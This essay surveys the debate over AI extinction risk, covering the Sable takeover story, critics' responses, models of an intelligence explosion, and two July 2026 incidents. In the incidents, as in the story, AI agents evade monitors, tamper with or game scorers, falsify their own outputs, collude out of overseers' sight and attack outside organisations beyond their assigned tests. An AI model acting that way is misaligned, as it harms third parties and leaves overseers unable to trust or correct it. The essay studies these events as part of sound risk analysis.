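A dangerous AI would have reason to behave well until it could win, because people who discovered its goals could still retrain it. In the story, a company called DeepAI gives its AI, Sable, hard mathematical problems and uses a smaller AI to watch its thoughts. Sable develops a way of thinking that the smaller AI doesn't recognise. It then influences its own training so that the version released to the public also wants to escape. Copies of that version steal Sable's weights, hack cryptocurrency to pay for computers, and release a virus that feels like a mild cold but causes cancer a month later.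 People desperate for cures then give Sable more and more computing power.

Kraus thinks people could have stopped the catastrophe at several points. Researchers could have treated the AI's unfamiliar way of thinking as a warning, the company could have guarded the weights better, and laboratories could have made the virus harder to produce. Cheap AI monitors could read everything a system writes. Kraus also argues that intelligence is different from power, and that a superintelligence might face billions of other capable AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side either, so the agents might cooperate with one another and exclude humanity.

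A second objection concerns the time before an AI can win. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, by an alignment researcher, argues that Sable's strategy would require AI systems to hide their intentions perfectly for several generations while still making mistakes at everything else. People would probably see a series of increasingly large failures. A reader replied that revealing yourself early is "an obviously dumb strategy", which a superintelligence would avoid. That answers the objection for a superintelligence, but less capable systems come first, and some of them should be bad at hiding their intentions.

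The strong form of premise 4 therefore requires a lot to be true. A weaker form does not require perfect concealment, only that people see the failures, explain them away and carry on. The researcher accepts that this could happen, and describes it as having many shots and missing them all.

Kraus thinks the story assumes too readily that people would be careless. In it, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no government has meaningful rules for AI. AI did help prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. By then employees of AI companies and US senators were already publicly worried, so Kraus was right that alarm could come first. It is still unclear whether that alarm will lead to effective control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect little from it, because they think humanity responds badly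 to shocks.

### Humanity gets no second try

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist having its goals changed, and After, when it could do both if it tried. Developers have to align the AI Before and rely on the alignment lasting After, since nobody can safely test whether a system would take over when it really has the chance. They compare this to choosing a dictator. You could first make your colleague Bob the mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople could still beat him up, so you would learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army.

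In the non-review, the researcher answers that there would be many Bobs. One would work as an intern, a later one would manage a team, and others might run a town and then a province. Developers would learn from each. If ability grows steadily, an alignment method shouldn't work one day and fail completely after a single large computation, as happens with Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people can learn from weaker systems, but they don't think steady progress removes the gap between failures people can survive and failures that are fatal. They argue that however gradually AI crosses that gap, the methods that worked before it must keep working afterward.

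One reader of the post replied that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so two environments can differ without the difference mattering. Another pointed out that the difference sometimes does matter, because AI models often look good under light optimisation and then exploit flaws in their scoring when developers push harder. Either side would change its conclusion if it changed its mind about whether safety lessons carry over to much stronger systems. If they do, steady progress gives people many chances to learn, but if they don't, the earlier successes are falsely reassuring.

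*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* defends the premise with cases from engineering and war. NASA built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates from Earth so that engineers could correct mistakes after launch. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the lander's battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. An AI that resisted retraining would similarly have disabled the means of fixing it.

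France's defeat in 1940 illustrates a different point, that many small attempts can still be part of a single large one. The French army had learned from the First World War, built the Maginot Line and had many separate chances to fight German soldiers. But it misjudged how quickly the Germans could cross the Ardennes forest, and France fell before it could apply the lesson from that mistake.

These cases show that careful people can fail at something they get to do only once, but not how often they do. The non-review criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for leaving out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. Even Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the update that ended its mission.

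### What sympathetic reviewers accept

Several reviewers accept most of the argument but are less certain of its conclusion. One, in another post titled *Book Review*, agrees but would add "probably" before "dies". Alexander accepts that people do not know how to give AI specific goals, and that a smarter species can displace others as humans displaced chimpanzees, but his p(doom) is below 25%. He mainly objects that Sable becomes dangerous through a newly invented technique that makes it suddenly smarter. He prefers *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped to write, in which an AI becomes misaligned over months of testing and people gradually give it control of the economy because doing so is profitable. Alexander has argued with Yudkowsky and Soares about the sudden jump and still doesn't understand why they expect it. Kraus suggests they may be thinking of how far human intelligence surpassed that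 of chimpanzees once human brains had grown several times larger.

Without the sudden jump, premises 4 and 5 are weaker, because people have longer to notice problems and try remedies. The premises could still hold, since people might waste that time.

Alexander also asks why this argument deserves action when similar ones do not. Most people who hear that sperm counts, insect populations or birth rates are collapsing wait for firmer evidence. Waiting was the right response to fears of overpopulation, which led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, but the wrong response to COVID in early 2020, when it was still mostly in China. Alexander thinks the warning about AI deserves more concern than most, partly because people may be unable to react once a superintelligence exists, but admits that this is a matter of judgement.

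Someone can accept the argument without accepting the book's remedy, which is an international ban on developing superintelligence, with military strikes on illegal data centres as a last resort. Alexander considers this remedy proportionate if the premises are true. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a reviewer who in effect endorses the argument but calls the demands unreasonable and would settle for a 1% reduction in risk.

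### Routes that need no rebellious machine

People could also cause a catastrophe with AI that does exactly what they tell it to do. Solving alignment would not prevent this, and might make some such catastrophes easier to cause.

Deliberate misuse is the simplest case. An attempt to kill very large numbers of people can fail at many steps. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine terrorists who rehearse an attack in an AI simulation of the world until they have removed the errors. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* covers new weapons that AI helps design and a nuclear war that begins with AI monitoring.

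A race between companies or states adds danger even if nobody wants a disaster. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country that races may be overtaken, provoke a war, or neglect safety and lose control of its own AI. War becomes more likely partly because AI is harder to assess than missiles, so both sides may overrate their own AI and expect to win. A government might also strike first if it feared that an enemy's AI would soon find its submarines. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, but a mistaken fear could still start a war. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet racing to build superintelligence, which suggests that American policy could still affect whether a full race begins.

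Accidents can happen in organisations without malice or an arms race. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point to unsafe deployment decisions and to responsibility so divided that nobody acts. Shared systems make such failures worse. If banks, hospitals and power companies all depend on one model, a single fault can stop them all at once, when they most need each other.

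AI could also concentrate power in the hands of a few people. A dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but someone with enough obedient AI systems would need far fewer of them. That person might not seem dangerous beforehand. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* suggests that people who broadly agree about what is good today might, with much more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic. Whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on how the term is defined, because a small part of humanity would still control the future.

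Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human control over the systems people depend on, without any single event that anyone would call a takeover. Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues discuss it in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Critch and Tsimerman summarise as the slow loss of politics, the economy or culture. Governments now need people as taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need them as workers and customers, which gives both reasons to keep people alive and fairly content. If AI fills those roles more cheaply, those reasons weaken. Each replacement may be sensible by itself, since companies lose business if they refuse to automate and ministers lose arguments if they ignore good AI advice.

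Alexander compares humans' loss of influence to kings and nobles fading into the background, and regards it as less catastrophic than AI turning on humanity. It could also be reversible. Sienicki and Sienicki count it as an existential outcome only if people permanently lose any realistic way to regain influence. This may be more likely if events move too fast for people to take part in decisions, although AI Impacts notes that AI could also speed up human participation.

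### Which scenarios end in extinction

Critch and Tsimerman sort scenarios into five categories and assign each one to the first that fits. The first category covers deaths that nobody intended. The other four cover killing intended by a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI, in that order. A scenario can fall into one of these four even if the intention was to kill only some people.

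These categories cover every case, but they can separate similar disasters and group different ones together. For example, a superintelligence that boiled the oceans with waste heat, without trying to kill anyone, would fall into the same category as a slow economic decline. The classification also covers killing "all or almost all" humans, which may fall short of extinction. If 99.9% of the world's 8.2 billion people died, 8.2 million would remain.

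Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. They argue that anyone predicting extinction has to explain why nobody intervenes in time and why no scattered group survives and adapts. Critch and Tsimerman wrote a story for each of their five categories, and some of the stories meet this test better than others.

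In the story about states, countries program drone fleets to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line. Each response triggers a larger one until the war kills almost everyone. People in remote places might survive if the drones ran out of targets, fuel or spare parts. In the story about institutions, a robotics company at war with its own government releases a lethal germ and keeps the vaccine for its employees. Most people die, but the employees should survive. In the third story, terrorists kill "most or all" people, depending on whether their attack reaches every isolated community.

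The other two stories lead more convincingly to extinction, because the pressure on survivors continues. In the unintentional one, robots become most of the world's workers, consumers and voters. Solar panels replace farms because machines need electricity, not food, and most of the remaining people starve or die from other effects of the machine economy. In the AI story, two systems win a war alongside human allies, keep the survivors entertained, and build an economy that can run without them. They then use living things, including people, as raw material.

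Extinction seems to require either an event that reaches everyone or something that keeps destroying what survivors need. A self-sufficient machine economy could do the second, which is why misaligned superintelligence and extreme gradual disempowerment are the clearest routes to extinction. War, terrorism and organisational accidents are more likely to cause mass death or collapse than extinction. They could still contribute to extinction by leaving people too weak to control AI, or by leading them to give it more authority in an emergency, as people do with Sable.

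### What evidence would count against each step

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is a critique of the book, according to the references for 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*. Nobody can safely test the whole story, but people can look for evidence against its parts. Evidence against one route to catastrophe doesn't rule out the others, and evidence against a strong premise may not rule out a weaker one.

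| Premise or route | What a forecast needs from it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI comes to exceed people | It must happen before people know how to build such AI safely | Progress stalls for years despite heavy investment and AI that does research, or governments enforce a lasting halt |
| 2. Training produces goals nobody chose | Near-certainty needs failure almost every time; a serious risk needs only that developers cannot detect it | Researchers identify a model's goals from its internal workings and correctly predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, over several generations |
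| 3. Most goals reward gaining resources and avoiding shutdown | Near-certainty needs this of almost any goal that training is likely to produce | Capable agents with varied goals accept shutdown and decline extra resources, even when they could finish a task by refusing |
| 4. AI can hide its aims and win | Either concealment works, or people ignore the warnings | Auditors reliably find secret aims that other researchers have planted in capable models, and security holds against determined attacks by AI |
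| 5. Humanity gets no second try | Lessons from weaker systems must fail to carry over | Safety methods developed on weak models keep working after large jumps in ability and in access to the world |
| Deliberate misuse | Mass death; extinction only if an attack reaches isolated groups | Defences such as vaccines and controls on dangerous materials improve faster than AI helps attackers |
| Racing | War, or less care over premises 2 to 5 | Rivals agree on limits that each can verify, and people keep control of nuclear launches |
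| Accidents in organisations | Collapse, if failures spread and people cannot repair the damage | Essential services keep running when operators switch off a shared AI system without notice |
| Concentration of power | Permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | Courts, legislatures and rivals repeatedly overrule those who control the strongest AI |
| Gradual disempowerment | Permanent disempowerment; extinction if machines take what people need to live | People reverse important decisions to delegate, and keep their incomes and political influence as AI does more of the work |

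## Testing the premise that AI will far outstrip people

Most informed sceptics of the first premise, that AI will come to far exceed people, now accept that AI is improving quickly. They doubt that AI can improve without people, that its progress can keep speeding up, or that a brilliant system in a laboratory would soon have much power outside it. The evidence on all three points changed a great deal during 2026.

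### What AI could do by late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks.

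Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had found that rate and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but growth had not slowed by November. If the rate holds until mid-2028, the time horizon will be about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work.

Time horizons are a limited measure of ability. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and most of the tasks involve software. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that even an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability at this kind of task. The system might still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can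 check answers, and warned that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

Programming matters more here than most subjects because it is a large part of building AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI's share of the code approved at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed there with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

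In mathematics, AI has gone beyond what any person had managed. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, which up to 10,000 AI agents had worked on together. It released hundreds of AI-written manuscripts on 6 October, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

### Whether AI can improve without people

Klainerman accepts that these are great achievements but denies that they bring runaway improvement any closer. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but people had designed its learning method. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the software of a coding agent, sometimes in ways that improve its later rewrites, and tests each change on programming problems. AlphaEvolve has worked on algorithms for training its own language model. In every case people chose the goal and decided how to measure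 success. A self-sustaining system would have to keep improving with only computing resources, power and data from outside.

Klainerman compares the task to making life from simple chemicals. Scientists have attempted this for seventy years and can produce many of the components, but they cannot get the processes to sustain one another. In one experiment on making lipids, the molecules that form cell membranes, the yield fell sharply when researchers added another compound. AI research could run into a similar obstacle. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a technical survey of self-improving systems, cautions that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration.

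The comparison is a good reason not to infer a runaway process from a few working parts, but it is weak evidence that such a process is impossible. Chemists have never built a complete system from scratch, whereas an AI company already has one, made up of people and software, and can hand it over to AI one task at a time. The rise from 1% to 26% at Anthropic suggests that this is happening. The forecast could also come true with people still involved, since a superintelligence that engineers and AI built together could be just as dangerous.

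Klainerman also questions whether AI can be trained to produce major new ideas. Companies train AI on objectives that people supply, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code. Klainerman asks what objective would have led a system to discover calculus, or to get from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. The mathematician Niels Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois later explained why by studying the symmetries of an equation's solutions, an idea that transformed algebra. Klainerman considers work like Galois's the creative core of mathematics, and he argues that a machine can prove theorems without showing that it can do such work. He finds the Navier–Stokes solution technically impressive but says it teaches us little about real fluids, because it depends on a specially designed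 outside force.

It is hard to say how much this matters for the forecast. Millions of competent AI researchers might never make a discovery as original as Galois's, but they would only need to if present methods aren't enough to build better AI. Some dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, seem to depend more on skill within an existing framework than on new concepts.

### Whether progress gets harder faster than AI gets better

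In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, because fast growth often ends. For example, a well-known model published in 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

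Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas become harder to find. Researchers find the easiest ideas first, and each later one takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

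Chips nevertheless kept improving at roughly the same rate throughout that period because companies put far more people and money into the research. Diminishing returns slow progress only if research effort fails to keep up. Human effort cannot grow quickly for ever, but as AI improves, it could do more of the research itself.

Chan and colleagues use a simple model to show when that would be enough. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research effort. Software then improves at the rate

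dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

Here β measures how quickly further improvements become harder, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. Once AI does all the research, the model assumes that doubling software quality, A, also doubles research effort, E. Each doubling of A makes the next one 2^β times as hard but lets the research force get 2^λ times as much done, so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

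The first column of figures below uses Chan and colleagues' averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. The second column keeps the same rise in difficulty but halves λ to represent a hypothetical case in which AI researchers mostly duplicate one another's work.

| | r = 1.39 | r = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| Values of λ and β | 1.40 and 1.01 | 0.70 and 1.01 |
| Difficulty of the next doubling | 2.0 times as great | 2.0 times as great |
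| Output of the research force | 2.6 times as great | 1.6 times as great |
| Length of the first doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Length of the second | 3.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Length of the ninth | 16 days | 25 months |
| Time for all nine | 17 months | about 9 years |

After nine doublings, the software is 512 times as good in both cases. With the higher ratio, progress is by then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so work that would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks. With the lower ratio, AI is still improving, but people have far longer to respond.

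Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth. The central estimates of r for the three areas run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one to 0.38. The data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, which may have made software research look more productive than it was. The λ of 1.40 seems high too, because it means doubling the researchers more than doubles what they achieve, and economists usually assume λ is at most 1. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same would delay the tenfold acceleration only from about 17 months to 23, so the result depends much more on r.

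The model also treats extra copies of an AI as extra researchers. *Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson co-wrote, replies to sceptics such as Thorstad. In the comments, a reader objected that identical copies would not bring the new ideas and training that different researchers do. Davidson's co-author answered that copies could retrain and work on different problems, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept less and less talented ones. The reader replied that copies of one engineer would still share all of that engineer's blind spots. Both sides seem partly right, and how far each is right would affect λ.

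People still do much of the research, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI's contribution does not currently make progress self-sustaining. The paper uses an index that combines many AI tests, and calculates that for progress to sustain itself, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points after February 2025, while its engineers came to report that AI made them four times as productive. Taken at face value, that is a gain of 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%, per point. To reach 15%, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

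Some steps take time however much research effort is available. The ninth doubling in the table's faster case lasts 16 days, but a large training run can now take three months or more. Companies may avoid this delay by improving a finished model repeatedly or by training more efficiently, though nobody knows how much either method can achieve. Ord proves that growth cannot become infinite by any fixed date unless the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero, which is very unlikely. Growth could still accelerate for a while, settle at a much faster steady rate and then level off as AI approaches some limit.

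This makes Bostrom's 18-month curve implausible as a literal prediction, and Thorstad is right to reject the assumption that such growth would continue. But the argument for catastrophe does not need infinite growth. *Rebooting the singularity* distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and finds the weak version nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. Compressing a few years of research into several months might overwhelm the people who are supposed to check each new system.

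### Whether intelligence brings power

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) offers a different reason for calm, arguing that AI will spread as other important technologies have. It counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term does not imply that AI will have little effect. In this pattern, researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, some people start using them, and organisations eventually rearrange their work. The first stage can take months, while the last takes decades. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with electricity and changed nothing else, which did not work well. It took 40 years to learn to redesign the factory around the assembly line.

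In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan gave unreliability as one reason for slow adoption. Over roughly two years of model releases, the accuracy of AI agents rose sharply, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A business can hand over work to an agent that always succeeds at a known 70% of its tasks, but not to one that might fail at any of them 30% of the time.

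Narayanan takes self-improvement seriously but denies that it leads automatically to superintelligence. A company could say that its AI had built a successor when the AI had only tried many small changes and kept the ones that worked. This falls far short of replacing the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. Computation also could not remove every obstacle. Trials of a new medicine often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, and chaos makes precise weather forecasts a year ahead impossible. Narayanan adds that people are limited more by their knowledge and tools than by their biology, so better AI also makes people more capable.

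These are strong arguments against expecting a sudden transformation of the economy. If they are right, gradual disempowerment would also be slower, and a hostile AI would have fewer robots and automated factories to take over. They are less reassuring about loss of control, because an AI system that acts on its own does not have to wait for anyone to adopt it. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents involved in July's break-in were still in the company's own tests. An AI company can also put a new model to work on its own research almost at once. And an AI could gain power without being able to predict next year's weather, because it would only need to do better than its human opponents, who cannot predict the weather either.

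### Which doubts have held up

Doubts that AI could do intellectual work at the highest level, or contribute much to its own development, are now out of date. Klainerman wrote in October that leaving theorem proving entirely to AI was "still far from today's reality", which already looks too confident after the Riemann hypothesis. Thorstad thought in 2024 that the singularity hypothesis was false and that this "should be uncontroversial". Since then, Hinton, Bengio, Chan and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic have together called an intelligence explosion possible, although they mean years of progress in months, which is a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacked.

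The doubt about self-sustaining improvement still stands, since nobody has shown an AI system that keeps getting better without people. But it may not stand for long, because Chan and colleagues think newer models are probably approaching Cunningham's threshold. Thorstad's point about diminishing returns and Narayanan's about slow adoption are more secure, because they rest on evidence from many earlier technologies. They are reasons to expect delay, but they don't set an upper limit on what AI will eventually be able to do.

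No one can yet test whether AI can invent important concepts, partly because people have no agreed way to recognise an important concept when it is new. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman predicted in July that AI would propose insightful definitions within a few years, so mathematicians may soon have examples to debate. Narayanan's team is trying a more controlled test, in which AI agents work on research problems that people have solved but not yet published, and those people judge the results. The claim that adaptation takes decades will take decades to confirm. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* advises readers not to change their minds about this claim because of a single model release. That is sensible, but it means that little other than rapid, widespread change could count against the claim soon.

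Nobody can observe r under full automation until AI does all the research, and by then there may be little time to act on the measurement. AI companies could narrow the range of estimates now by publishing how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports.

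## Testing the premise that AI will escape human control

A superintelligence would not be dangerous if it wanted what people want, or if people could always stop it. Sceptics who accept that AI may far surpass people rely on at least one of these conditions. For years they and the pessimists argued mainly from theory and small laboratory demonstrations. Then, in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked people and organisations unconnected to the tests the agents were taking, so both sides had larger incidents to explain.

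### Whether developers can shape what an AI wants

In a much-discussed 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control", Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue for optimism and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They point out that most children grow up to be reasonably kind, even though parents can shape them only by crude means such as example, reward and punishment, and cannot adjust the connections in a child's brain.

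AI developers can read every weight in a network, choose what it sees, reset its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like. They also train it by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's score and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Pope and Belrose argue that a secret plan to kill people would not survive training, because gradient descent would break up the circuits behind the plan and reuse them to improve the score. They expect each generation of controllable AI to help people control the next.

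However, people can have a model's weights without understanding them. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* accepts that access to the weights is a reason for hope but argues that slow progress in interpreting them undermines it. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, thinks it could take decades to explain satisfactorily why a model wrote "apple" and not "banana".

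Gradient descent can also correct only what affects the score. If an AI hid its aims during training, as Sable does, its plan could improve its score, and training would leave the plan in place. This does not make such an AI likely, but Pope and Belrose's argument therefore works only for plans that are useless during training.

Byrnes also expects the most powerful AI to learn more as a brain does, changing its own weights while it works. People can hold a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it, and the results of an experiment on a system that keeps learning may soon be out of date. Byrnes asked Pope and Belrose to disavow the essay if future AI is trained very differently from language models. Belrose refused, replying that the argument depends only on developers being able to adjust the network directly, and adding that they can let a system keep learning during experiments.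 Three years later, the leading public models are still language models, so this objection has not yet weakened the optimists' case.

Another, stronger objection from Byrnes to the 1% figure is that some people would not keep AI under control even if there were an easy way to do it. Someone who badly wants to win a war, get rich or become famous may build an AI that pursues the same goal just as hard. Others will think it wrong to make AI subservient, or will want to see what happens. People would then have to use controlled AI to defend themselves against uncontrolled AI, and Byrnes leans towards thinking they would fail. A 1% estimate requires that control be technically easy, and that either nearly everyone uses it or the defenders win.

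*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025), a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, also compares training to upbringing. It argues that training is much more like learning than like evolution. Evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds little information compared with a brain and none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts the whole network. If a person grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, we can predict with some confidence that they will think so too.

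That is a good answer to the claim that evolution shows training must go wrong. It is a weaker reason to expect success, because children are born with a great deal already in place. Byrnes thinks most people want to fit in and be kind more because of evolution than because of their parents. He thinks the drives behind compassion might amount to a few hundred lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are. Language models may partly make up for lacking such drives by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains most of what people have thought about right and wrong, as well as most of the ways they have found to cheat.

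In the 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubted that useful AI would have to pursue goals single-mindedly. A good employee can get a lot done through habits, rules and a sense of what is reasonable, and companies might prefer AI that works like that. Grace also questioned whether a small error in an AI's values would be disastrous. AI has learned to draw convincing human faces, although nobody could write down exactly what a face looks like, so it might learn human values closely enough too.

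Drawing a typical face is an easier test than pursuing a value as far as possible. When a program searches for the image that a face detector scores highest, it often finds a pattern that nobody would recognize as a face. Small errors matter most in an AI that searches hard for the highest score. Grace's confidence about errors therefore depends partly on the claim that AI will not be so single-minded.

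### Whether people would step in

Barnett and colleagues do not think developers have to get an AI's goals right at the first attempt. People made cars and aircraft safer by using them, noticing problems and fixing them, and OpenAI improved its language models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 in much the same way. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They compare AI in this period to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which could not take over the world. If they are right, people will be able to survive their mistakes and learn from them, contrary to the premise that humanity gets no second try.

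The checkpoints argument applies similar reasoning to society as a whole. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs it from several sceptics' public remarks. It holds that before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and lose the ability to shut it down, and that they could refuse or intervene at any of these points.

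The psychologist Steven Pinker's response to the idea of a malevolent and all-powerful computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues add that a superintelligence would at first need people to supply its electricity and chips, just as people need plants for oxygen, and so would want to preserve humanity. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice if an AI tried to exterminate them, and then turn off the computers. He has since called AI an existential risk, though mainly because of what malicious people could do with it.

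Swoboda and colleagues reply that most of these checkpoints come too late. By definition, a superintelligence would plan, persuade and find security holes far better than people do. It could make money on the financial markets, impersonate officials, break into computer systems and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They think the decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint. But people would have to recognise that the next system was dangerous and agree not to build it, while companies under competitive pressure would have reasons to play down the danger. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

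This is convincing about a full superintelligence, but it ignores the period that matters most to Barnett and colleagues, when AI is dangerous but people can still beat it. The checkpoints argument has a simpler weakness. It concludes that people *can* prevent a catastrophe, but a forecast is about whether they *will*. Most pessimists already believe that people can, or they would not campaign. Five chances to intervene are much safer than one only if they can fail independently, and a race between companies or countries would make people less likely to take any of them.

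According to the human-frailty argument, AI threatens humanity only when combined with human recklessness, ignorance, greed or poor regulation. Society already has good reasons to reduce those failings, and doing so would also reduce the danger from AI. On this view, there is little need to spend much on studying how a superintelligence might take over.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks from AI would shrink if people behaved better, but they object to the argument's last step. People may have to study takeovers to learn which human failings matter most, and some failings may be impossible to overcome in time. The argument also risks becoming true by definition. If several careful research groups each published a harmless result, and the results were dangerous in combination, a defender could say that failing to foresee this was a human failing too. But then every accident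 with any technology would count as human frailty, and the argument would no longer help anyone decide what to do. The forecast is also no less alarming if AI escapes control because its makers were careless.

### What happened in July 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February that current systems showed early signs of the abilities they would need to escape human control, but were not yet capable enough to do so. It also warned that models were getting better at telling tests from real use, which makes it harder to predict from tests how they will behave.

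On 8 July, OpenAI started a large run of ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. OpenAI had unknowingly given many of them impossible tasks. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, noted in a summary with the same title that the agents needed only about four hours to develop a cheat that would produce the right answer to any task.

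The agents kept going because they believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had got the answer, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check. They set up research projects to fool or tamper with the scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data, mostly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. More than 90% of the agents already active on the message board when the attack began took part. In about 7% of the records METR examined, an agent had falsified the output of at least one command, though the examples METR saw were small and obvious trials.

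The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using its stolen access. A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company.

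The other incident, which came to light the same month, happened in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

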